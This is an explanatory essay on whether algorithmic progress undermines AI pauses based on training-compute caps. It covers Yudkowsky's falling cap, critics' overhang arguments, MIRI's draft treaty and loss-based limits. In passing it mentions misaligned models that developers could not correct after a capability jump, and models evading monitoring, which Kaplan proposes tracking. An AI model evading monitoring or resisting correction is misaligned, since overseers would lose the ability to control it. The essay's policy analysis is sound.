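# Does algorithmic progress defeat a pause built on compute caps?

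## Why a limit on training compute has to fall over time

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computation anyone may use to train a single AI model. Many proposals to pause AI development rely on one because the most capable models have come from very large training runs, which need thousands of specialised chips, and governments can count chips more easily than they can judge what a model can do. But developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation, so a fixed cap permits stronger models every year. Supporters of a pause say the cap must therefore fall over time. Opponents doubt that it can fall far enough, or for long enough, to be worth having.

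### Counting operations

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, and training repeatedly adjusts them as the model works through data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, convert one into the other for Nvidia's A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) of the kind used for most AI training. It can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so a week at full speed comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 5,300 of these chips a week, or a hundred of them a year. Real runs need somewhat more chips or time because they never reach full speed.

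Developers can work out the total training compute before they start. As a rule of thumb, training an ordinary language model takes six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens therefore takes roughly 10^24 FLOP.

Compute appeals to regulators mostly because it can be estimated before a model is trained. Nobody can test a model's skill at breaking into computer networks, for example, until the model exists, and by then its owner can use it and a thief can copy it. Heim and Koessler describe other advantages. The company that rents out the chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. Cheating is also hard, because with methods held fixed, a developer who trains with less compute gets a weaker model. A developer might be able to get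 a low score on a capability test, by contrast, without weakening the model much. Training also costs more as compute rises. Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for a run of 10^26 FLOP at about $70 million, which keeps most universities and small firms out of scope.

Some laws already use training compute as a threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and the National Law Review lists obligations there that are now in effect. California also reviews its definitions every year. Under the criteria in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, reviewers must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does.

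A developer who crosses one of these thresholds has to publish, test or report, but may go on training, so none of them is a cap. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only for this milder use. They argue that compute predicts a model's loss (its average error, for a language model in predicting text), loss predicts capability, and capability predicts danger, but that each link is loose. They would use compute as a first filter, then use tests of the finished model to decide what precautions it needs. A cap stops training on the basis of this crude measure alone, which is hard to justify unless one thinks that testing the finished model may come too late.

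A compute cap also has to specify which stages of training count. After pretraining, the first stage, developers refine a model through methods such as reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, since in 2024 fine-tuning usually added only around 1% to the total. They acknowledged that improvements made after pretraining could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California's count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This wider count is safer for a cap, because under the narrow one a developer could stop pretraining just below the limit and use the rest of its compute in later stages.

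### Doing more with fewer operations

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lets a model reach a given capability with less training compute. A lot of it comes from better training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of a published training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer recipes helped by changing the model's architecture and the procedure that adjusts its parameters. Newer data, which was more widely gathered and better filtered, helped about three times as much. Their training runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, so the split may differ for large models.

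The effect on a fixed limit is already visible. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is below California's threshold. On the forum LessWrong, the user backslashN called this bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, and gave an example based on his own guesses. If Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the improvements of 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of three, a model as good as Fable 5.0 would still need 10^26 FLOP.

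Regulators might instead limit the result of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Anthropic's disclosure of its own loss figures came in a reply to that proposal, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). A limit on loss would not have to change each time someone found a way to pretrain with less compute, because it sets a level of performance rather than an amount of compute. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, and someone has to measure it on the model itself, which an inspector who counts chips from outside cannot do. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

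Compute remains easier to police, but a fixed threshold goes out of date. The people who write reporting rules know this, though they disagree about which way the threshold should move. In a framework for US legislation, Anthropic (2026) proposes a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, reviewed at least once a year, and concedes that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall. Heim and Koessler see better algorithms as a reason to lower a threshold and cheaper chips as a reason to raise it, because otherwise the rules start to burden small firms. Orrick presents California's yearly review mainly as a way to avoid that burden. Raising the threshold to spare small firms is a sensible tradeoff for a reporting rule. But a cap that exists to keep a capability out of everyone's hands is meant to restrict small firms too, so only evidence that models of that size are harmless would justify raising it.

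### Yudkowsky's proposal

Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the idea of a falling cap into public debate with an essay in TIME on 29 March 2023. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has argued for two decades that AI smarter than people could end human life. He was responding to an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. He did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little.

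He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and he wanted the large GPU clusters shut down. Governments would cap the computing power used to train any one model, and would lower the cap over time "to compensate for more efficient training algorithms." Governments and militaries would get no exemption. He could imagine an exemption for systems trained only on biology, but said he would drop even that if it complicated matters. States would track every GPU sold and quickly sign agreements to stop the work from moving abroad. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation.

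The enforcement clause drew most of the attention, and Yudkowsky added two notes within days. He wrote that he meant to bind countries that had not signed, and admitted that this goes beyond what arms-control treaties normally do. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent, and said he was not proposing a nuclear first strike. He also said he did not expect anyone to adopt the plan.

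The falling ceiling was part of the policy from the start, so Yudkowsky had already anticipated the critics' point that algorithms improve. His essay gives no figures for the starting level, the rate of descent, or the point at which the descent stops, though MIRI later drafted a more specific international agreement. Yudkowsky does hint at how long the cap might have to last. He notes that AI took more than sixty years to reach its 2023 level and suggests that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long, or about thirty years.

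He wants to act before a model exists, rather than test it afterwards, because he thinks a failure with superhuman AI would leave nobody to learn from it. If he is right, it matters more that compute can be limited before training than that it measures danger only loosely. But Heim and Koessler's two-step scheme looks better if dangerous models give some warning first, since it spares the many large models that turn out to be harmless.

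### The arithmetic of a falling cap

Suppose that some dangerous capability needs F operations of training compute today, and that algorithmic progress divides the requirement by g every year. After t years the capability needs

F / g^t

operations, and a cap is safe only while it stays below that figure. If the cap starts m times below F, at F/m, then it can stand still until g^t has grown to equal m. That gives it

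ln(m) / ln(g)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The margin m buys time, but each further year costs another factor of g.

| Yearly progress | Cap starts 10 times below F | 100 times below F | 1,000 times below F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10.0 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |

Nobody knows F. Yudkowsky says in the essay that the critical thresholds may not be obvious and that no one can calculate in advance what happens when. Heim and Koessler, who are far less alarmed, also describe high uncertainty about the risk at any given level of compute. A government that sets its cap at 10^24 FLOP therefore can't tell from the table where it stands. It may have a thousandfold margin or none at all, in which case the cap failed on the day it took effect. At threefold yearly progress, a tenfold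 error in the estimate of F shifts the deadline by about two years.

A government can partly avoid this problem by lowering the cap g-fold each year, which keeps the gap between the cap and the danger level at m, whatever m is. It then needs a good estimate of g, but it only has to know F well enough to set the first cap below it. A cap that falls too slowly still helps. If progress is threefold a year and the cap halves each year, the margin shrinks by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 3, and a hundredfold margin lasts eleven years instead of four. If officials revise the cap once a year, as California does with its definitions, they have to set it at least g times below the danger level each time, or the danger level will fall below the cap before the next review.

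If g = 3, a round figure for illustration (measured rates vary a good deal), a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP and is divided by g each year falls to 3.3 × 10^23 after one year, 3.7 × 10^22 after three, and 3 × 10^21 after a little over five. A consumer graphics card that sustains 10^14 operations a second performs about 3 × 10^21 in a year. So a training run that would at first have taken one such card more than three centuries could, in principle, be done in about a year on a desktop computer. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed, the cost of the run falls from about $700,000 to about $2,000.

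The calculation counts only operations, and a single card may lack the memory to train a model of the required size. Using several cards would solve that problem and finish the training sooner. Nora Belrose and other critics of a pause cite the eventual need to restrict ordinary computers as a main reason to reject the policy.

The assumption of a constant g is more doubtful. Over the thirty years that Yudkowsky mentions, threefold annual progress compounds to a factor of 2 × 10^14, and the cap would end at about 5 billion operations, which the same card performs in a twenty-thousandth of a second. Nobody is going to train a dangerous AI with that little compute, so the rate has to slow at some point. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses one possible reason, which is that many improvements have their full effect only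 in large runs. He illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of input. It might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP. If the most important improvements behave like this, the compute needed for a dangerous model will fall more slowly as it nears what a single card can supply, and the cap will take longer than five years to get there.

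## The critics' case that the limit ends at ordinary computers or in a sudden jump

In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a debate on pausing AI. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, yet several opposed a pause. Two of their objections form a dilemma for compute caps. The first is that a lasting pause would require lowering the cap until it covered ordinary computers. The second is that ending the pause would let developers suddenly train much stronger models than before.

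### A limit that reaches ordinary computers

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarised the debate in *Pause For Thought* (2023). He imagines a government that lets nobody except heavily regulated companies own a computer bigger than a laptop. In 2023 nobody could train a good AI on a laptop, or even on a cluster of them. But training methods and laptops improve every year, so eventually, perhaps decades later, a laptop will be enough. The government can then ban all computing, restrict people to older and older machines (he suggests MS-DOS computers from 1990, then punch cards), or accept that someone will build the AI.

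Even if this argument is right, a pause could last a long time, though not forever. Alexander tried an online forecasting tool that put the singularity, the point where AI transforms the world beyond prediction, at 2040. When he entered the most drastic computing restrictions it allowed, the date moved to 2070. The tool is only a toy, but that thirty-year delay is about as long as Yudkowsky suggested it might take to make superhuman AI safe. So someone could accept that a pause must eventually end and still want one.

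Matthew Barnett, who also wrote for the debate, expected better hardware as well as better algorithms to weaken the limit. Based on an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs, he reckoned that 10^24 FLOP should eventually be enough to train an AI with human-level abilities. That much computation cost about $1 million in 2023. The price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945, so even if an international ban made chips ten times as expensive, a decade of progress might bring the price back down. If computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, then in about 21 years a graphics card that costs the same as one does today could do Barnett's training run in a year. This assumes no algorithmic progress beyond what his estimate includes.

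Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the AI research group EleutherAI, argued similarly in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause gets harder to enforce each year because training hardware keeps getting cheaper and smaller. She and Barnett worry most about the power that enforcement would require. Barnett notes that governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, even though every government loses revenue to them. A country that broke an AI pause could gain far more than a tax haven does, perhaps becoming richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined. He concludes that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state, and that a culture of surveillance could outlive the pause. He calls this conclusion uncertain, and says he would accept such a state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent.

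In the comments under her essay, Belrose put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30 to 40% if a global pause worked, and the chance of existential catastrophe from a failure to align AI at roughly 1 to 2%. On those numbers, a successful pause would be a terrible deal. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view of the risk from AI would reach the opposite conclusion even if they accepted her estimate for tyranny.

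I don't think the estimate of tyranny is well supported, though.

David Manheim, another participant, pointed out that treaties have restricted nuclear weapons, ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning without producing a world government. Alexander thinks it silly to worry about dictatorship here, since treaties usually fail because states don't sign or comply with them. He expects the public to drop its support for a ban once it interferes with their laptops or gaming machines. He thereby answers the fear of tyranny, but he also concedes that the pause would collapse at about that point. Belrose can accept that conclusion, since she argues that a global pause would probably fail and would be harmful if it succeeded.

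Greg Colbourn, who supports a pause, offered a more practical answer in a comment under Belrose's essay. He suggested that governments would lower the FLOP limit as algorithms improved and enforce it through the few large chip makers and data-centre suppliers. They would also restrict hardware development before just anyone could afford enough compute to exceed the limit. This puts most of the burden on chip makers rather than laptop owners. But it doesn't address the graphics cards people already own, and algorithmic progress alone could bring the cap down to a level those cards can reach.

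### A jump in capability when the pause ends

An overhang is a stock of unused hardware or algorithms that builds up during a pause and could be used all at once when it ends. Belrose is concerned with hardware. The pause proposals she had in mind, including the 2023 open letter, restricted AI software but left chip research alone. She assumes that the price-performance of GPUs doubles every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it improves 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. If governments lift the pause all at once, developers can put the whole gain into their next training runs.

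Belrose thinks such a jump is dangerous because developers practice alignment (getting an AI to do what they intend) by watching how a model behaves and correcting it. If each model is only a little stronger than the last, they have time to do this, and models they already trust can help. After a jump, they could face a model much smarter than themselves and all their trusted models put together, and might be unable to correct it. She expects almost all of the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI to come from jumps like this. Yudkowsky fears them too, and she quotes him on the danger of having only one try. But he expects a jump even without a pause, so continuing without one does not seem safer to him.

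Belrose also expects governments to lift the pause in a hurry. She assumes that some countries stay out and keep advancing. As they catch up, the pausing countries come under pressure to resume, and the timing becomes a culture war issue with little connection to the state of safety research. Manheim called this a straw man, because nobody in the debate wanted to stop for a while and then remove every limit. Colbourn said that any serious pause would continue until there was a global consensus on how to align AI, and asked when a treaty had ever had a fixed expiry date. The naval treaties between the world wars did, and they lapsed at the end of 1936. A pause without an expiry date can still end abruptly. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman mentions that courts might strike it down, or that a rival's progress might frighten a government into repealing it.

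Barnett worries that governments may instead keep extending the pause, or lift it only very slowly, because everyone can foresee a jump when it ends, and the jump would be bigger the longer the pause lasts. He compares this to Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, which was supposed to last three months and became part of a permanent phase-out. If fear of the jump keeps the cap in place, the cap will keep falling towards ordinary computers.

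### Replies to the overhang argument

The obvious remedy is to lift the cap gradually. Belrose answers that the hardware available for legal training would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. She is right about the speed. If governments released a ten-year overhang over another ten years, developers would get the four stored doublings plus four new ones, so their hardware would double every 15 months instead of every 30. But the increase would be gradual, and until the last day developers would have less computing power than if the pause had never happened. Belrose also argues that politicians are unlikely to manage a careful schedule. This is more persuasive, because a government might abandon even a well-designed schedule during a crisis.

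Pausing hardware as well would shrink the overhang. Belrose considers this much harder politically, since consumer electronics, business and science all use GPUs. But lost time in manufacturing is hard to recover, which is why a commenter under *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a forum post drafted in 2023, preferred to target chip factories. If a large factory opens five years late, its owner cannot make up the delay the way a software developer might.

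The post argues that even a pause on training would leave a smaller overhang than critics assume. If companies can't train larger models, they have less reason to buy chips, pay for research or build the tools that large runs need, and fewer people enter the field. Some of that work has to happen in sequence, so developers could not do it all in the first month after the pause. The post also argues that the last stretch before superhuman AI might have taken only a couple of years anyway, in which case safety researchers would lose much useful time only if developers used up the overhang within months.

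One commenter replied that a three-year pause could lead to a training run effectively 32,000 times larger. The estimate multiplies a 64-fold improvement in hardware by an equal gain from algorithms and an eightfold rise in spending. The hardware figure assumes three new generations of graphics cards in three years, each four times as fast as the last. At Belrose's rate, hardware would improve only 2.3-fold in that time. With threefold yearly progress in algorithms and the same rise in spending, the total would be about 500-fold, which is still a big jump but comes mostly from algorithms and spending.

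The commenter's argument about demand was stronger. People would keep buying chips to run existing models, so a cap on training would not stop hardware companies from investing. The cap's effect on demand would probably shrink the overhang, but there is little reason to think it would eliminate the overhang.

Hardware progress alone doesn't cancel the benefit of a long pause. The same commenter put the historical growth of the largest training runs at threefold a year, and at that rate a 16-fold increase takes two and a half years. Suppose a ten-year pause also stopped algorithmic progress, and developers used the whole 16-fold hardware overhang as soon as it ended, without spending more. They would still be more than seven years behind where they would otherwise have been, but they would have lost two and a half years of gradual growth in which to test each model before training the next.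 Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much researchers can learn about alignment from weaker models, and Belrose and the supporters of a pause disagree about that.

Developers may also be unable to use all of the extra compute immediately. AI Impacts contrasts two simple models. In one, a laboratory that resumes after a pause catches up with the old trend. In the other, it continues at the old rate from where it stopped. Stein-Perlman expects an outcome between the two, because laboratories learn from each run. A run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the laboratory had done one of 10^27 FLOP the year before.

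History is little help in choosing between these models. Jeffrey Heninger (2023), in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, looked for technologies that jumped back to their old trend after a pause and found none. When a reader suggested warships after the naval treaties, Heninger replied in the comments that tonnage figures seemed to show an overhang for the US Navy, and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. Even the American case is weak evidence, since the approach of the Second World War would have set off a rapid build-up anyway. But the lack of examples doesn't tell us much about AI, because few technologies have gone through a pause while one of their main inputs kept getting cheaper.

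Stein-Perlman replied differently in a comment under Belrose's essay. Suppose governments set the cap just below the compute needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Better algorithms, and more computing power for running finished models, would eventually produce AGI under the cap. The pause would never have to end, so there would be no sudden release of hardware.

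This works if the aim is to slow AI down and keep progress smooth. Stein-Perlman wanted something like that, and suggested a ceiling of around 10^26 FLOP that would double every year. But it doesn't help anyone who wants to prevent AGI, because the overhang becomes harmless only once the cap has failed to stop AGI. Yudkowsky would lower the cap to prevent that failure, but this again raises the question of what happens when the pause ends.

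### How continued research enlarges the jump

Belrose's 16-fold figure leaves out algorithms because she considered a pause that covered software but not hardware. A compute cap on its own leaves researchers free to keep improving algorithms. Suppose they make threefold progress every year for ten years, and governments divide the cap by three each year to keep up. By the end, the cap is 1/3^10, or about 1/59,000, of its original level. Legal models are no stronger than they were ten years earlier, but the better algorithms still exist. If governments then restored the original cap, developers could train a model that would have taken about 59,000 times as much compute as the cap allows with the old methods. If governments removed the cap, the same budget would also buy 16 times as many operations, for a combined gain of about 945,000-fold.

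| Policy over ten years | Gain that reaches legal models during the pause | Gain waiting when the cap goes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap, research continues | 59,000-fold | 16-fold |
| Cap divided by three each year, research continues | None | 945,000-fold |
| Fixed cap, research stops | None | 16-fold |

Lowering the cap keeps algorithmic gains out of legal models, but the gains still accumulate. If research continues, an effective cap therefore builds up a much larger jump than the one Belrose described. If research stops, algorithmic progress no longer forces the cap down, and only hardware gains contribute to the jump when the pause ends. Another commenter under *Against “argument from overhang risk”* made a similar point, guessing that a pause limited to training the largest models would leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place.

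These figures are illustrative, and ten years of threefold progress under a shrinking cap may be too much to expect. Davidson discusses improvements that help mainly in large runs, and AI Impacts mentions others that only become possible at scale. Researchers confined to small runs might miss the latter, which would make the stored gain smaller.

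## The advocates' case for restricting research as well as computing power

In 2023 campaigners drafted a treaty for a global compute cap. Two years later MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published its own draft, in which it accepts much of the critics' argument. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continues, inspectors will have to look for clusters a third the size of the previous year's, until ordinary consumer computers become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. They would rather stop the research that reduces the compute needed for training.

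### What the agreement would limit

The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join. It divides training runs by size.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors must approve and monitor the run |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |

Existing models get a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and anyone can download many of them. Governments can't stop people from running those models, but they might be able to prevent large improvements to them.

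A developer planning a run in the middle range would have to hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run, and they would allow only whitelisted methods. MIRI says these would probably be algorithms that existed before the agreement, so an unfamiliar one would be a sign of illegal research. Tests of the finished models would also show whether methods were improving despite the ban. Some specialised systems, such as those for self-driving cars or medicine, could be exempt even from the upper limit.

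The agreement would also require countries to place every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility within 120 days. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip with three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement (2026). Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely to run existing models.

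Someone with an unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s running at half their top speed could reach the lower threshold of 10^22 operations in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could probably find 10,000 chips in one place, are unsure about 1,000, and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Even so, they say the limit on unmonitored clusters may have to drop to eight chips. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares suggest a limit of eight top chips in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and would also outlaw publishing research into more efficient AI techniques.

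MIRI's research restrictions cover training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They also cover ways of spreading a training run across distant computers, which could help people get around the limit on clusters. Factories could keep making existing AI chips, but the restrictions also cover research on better ones, and this would shrink the hardware overhang. Research on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. An agency in each country would enforce the rules through interviews with researchers, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research.

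The cap could still be lowered if some restricted research continued anyway. A technical body would propose new thresholds, and in an emergency its director could change them immediately for thirty days. The 2026 summary has the same thresholds as the original draft.

### Why a compute cap is not enough

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research, the first being that algorithms steadily improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then in a little over four years a training run of 10^22 FLOP could achieve what takes 10^24 FLOP now. Sixteen unmonitored chips could then match, in about a week, a run that the agreement forbids today. If the restrictions slowed progress to 20% a year, the same improvement would take about 25 years. The restrictions could therefore do a lot of good without stopping every researcher.

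Occasional leaps are harder to plan for. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress. The largest model in the 2017 paper that introduced it took only about 2 × 10^19 FLOP to train. Under MIRI's agreement, that run would have needed no approval, so only the research restrictions could have stopped it. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with help from AI.

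The last reason is that somebody might find an alternative to deep learning, the family of methods behind nearly all current AI. Scher and colleagues think such an alternative would probably need far less compute, so the caps would offer little protection against it.

### Why the cap starts below the frontier

MIRI sets its upper threshold below the compute used for several strong models of 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the threshold. MIRI doesn't think R1 or the best models of 2025 were dangerous in the relevant sense, but says nobody knows how much compute a dangerous one would need. Researchers can use scaling laws to predict a model's loss from its training compute, but those laws apply to fixed algorithms and data, and loss doesn't precisely predict particular abilities. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff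 at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake hard.

There was also some evidence that the cliff might be close. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons. MIRI expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into force, during which algorithms would keep improving.

That delay quickly uses up the margin. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a developer could have matched R1 with 10^24 FLOP by about the spring of 2026, and MIRI says recent data suggest much faster progress. Matching R1 would not be a disaster, since R1 was not dangerous, but the same cap would be less cautious if governments adopted it in 2027 than it was in 2025.

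MIRI admits it is betting that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough to train a superintelligence (an AI much smarter than people at every mental task) with the methods available when the agreement starts. It is also betting that illegal research won't later make 10^22 FLOP enough. One commenter thought even 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on a single H100, might be enough. Enforcing a limit that low would be very impractical, so the commenter wanted a plan that didn't depend on it.

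This is damaging if existing methods could produce a superintelligence with 10^20 FLOP, because neither part of the agreement would then prevent it. But if it would take methods nobody has found yet, the commenter has given a strong reason to restrict research, because no cap could help once those methods were public.

### Watching researchers instead of computers

The agreement spares ordinary computer owners by placing much of the burden on researchers. They number in the tens of thousands, far fewer than computer owners, but officials would have to find out what each researcher is working on. MIRI's main precedent is nuclear weapons. Since 1946, American law has treated some information about them as secret from the moment someone produces it. AI research is harder to contain in one respect, because a new training method can be tested on hardware sold everywhere, whereas a bomb needs rare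 materials.

Restricting research also requires deciding which research counts. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) attempted a similar definition for rules on how AI companies use their compute. They concluded that the boundaries were too fuzzy for a perfect test and that it was better to include too much than too little. They could ignore work that takes very little compute, but MIRI can't do that as easily, because a small experiment might lead to an advance as important as the transformer.

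Enforcement also gets harder once AI systems can do the research themselves. Interviews and whistleblowers are useful when many people have to keep a secret, but capable AI systems would let a small group do the research. MIRI acknowledges that verification would become more difficult if the ability to automate research spread widely.

Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse central control of chips or the tracking of researchers. But they think the current path is far more likely to end in authoritarian rule. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. The agreement would prevent this while governments worked out better arrangements. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and limits what people may publish about nuclear research. They also say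 that shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency could reduce the risk of abuse.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon. It is less persuasive to someone like Belrose, who fears tyranny under a pause more than misaligned AI. It also doesn't answer Barnett's worry that the surveillance would outlast its purpose. But the agreement would need much less surveillance than the laptop ban Alexander imagined, if it stopped most algorithmic progress.

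Restricting research is controversial even among people who want to delay superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a plan that would delay superintelligence until 2040 but make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

### Countries that stay out, and the cost of waiting

Research in countries outside the agreement could undo much of its effect. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. They expect the two countries together could persuade nearly everyone else to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, or imposing sanctions. Members would also deny outsiders chips and chip-making equipment. As a last resort, they could use cyberattacks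 or military force against a project to build superintelligence, much as Yudkowsky proposed in 2023.

Export controls can keep chips out of a country, but they can't stop its researchers from publishing. If researchers in a non-member state published a training method that needed much less compute, anyone inside the coalition with a small cluster could try it. The whitelist would keep the method out of monitored runs, but nobody checks runs below 10^22 FLOP. The technical body would probably have to lower the thresholds, and the cap would again start to approach what ordinary computers can do. The research restrictions therefore need nearly worldwide participation, perhaps more than the limits on chips do.

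Waiting makes all of this harder, because more countries acquire chips and some may build secret data centres. If somebody trains a dangerous model before the agreement begins, governments will have to control who runs AI models as well as who trains them, and that will require more invasive inspections. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their plan would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but they warned that the technical situation could deteriorate. They also saw no political will to adopt it yet.

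### A moratorium without research limits

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that a cap might still be worth having if governments won't restrict research. His ideal was a global pause that also covered algorithms and hardware. But he thought, with very low confidence, that a US moratorium on training runs larger than those of the best existing models would probably be good even if it covered neither. It would show other countries how serious the threat was, and stronger measures might follow. He thought a pause would probably be bad if it rested on executive orders that the next administration could cancel, because developers might advance very quickly once the orders were cancelled.

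Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) defend imperfect limits more generally in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. The jump in progress may never come if the limit lasts or governments lift it gradually. On this view, an imperfect cap can be useful, particularly if safety researchers make good use of the first few years.

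### Limiting loss instead of compute

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki proposes limits on pretraining loss, which he also expresses as perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. Unlike a compute cap, these limits would not need revision when pretraining requires less compute. Companies would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

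A limit that didn't need revising would have been useful in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since the start of that year than between 2022 and 2025. Officials who had set a compute cap using the older trend could have fallen far behind in revising it.

But someone still has to decide where the limit goes. Pachocki expects important new capabilities once OpenAI's measure falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. It is therefore uncertain how low a loss is dangerous, just as it is uncertain how much compute is dangerous.

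Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 127 on the capability scale Kaplan used, while its later reasoning model o3 scored 149 with about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply. A loss limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, also differed little in pretraining, so a limit on loss could have left most of OpenAI's progress in those years unrestricted.

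Kaplan worries that such a limit would also lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models unintended behaviour. He would also track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Tracking these would reveal more of the danger, but most of the measurements require a finished model, and Yudkowsky and MIRI want to act before one exists.

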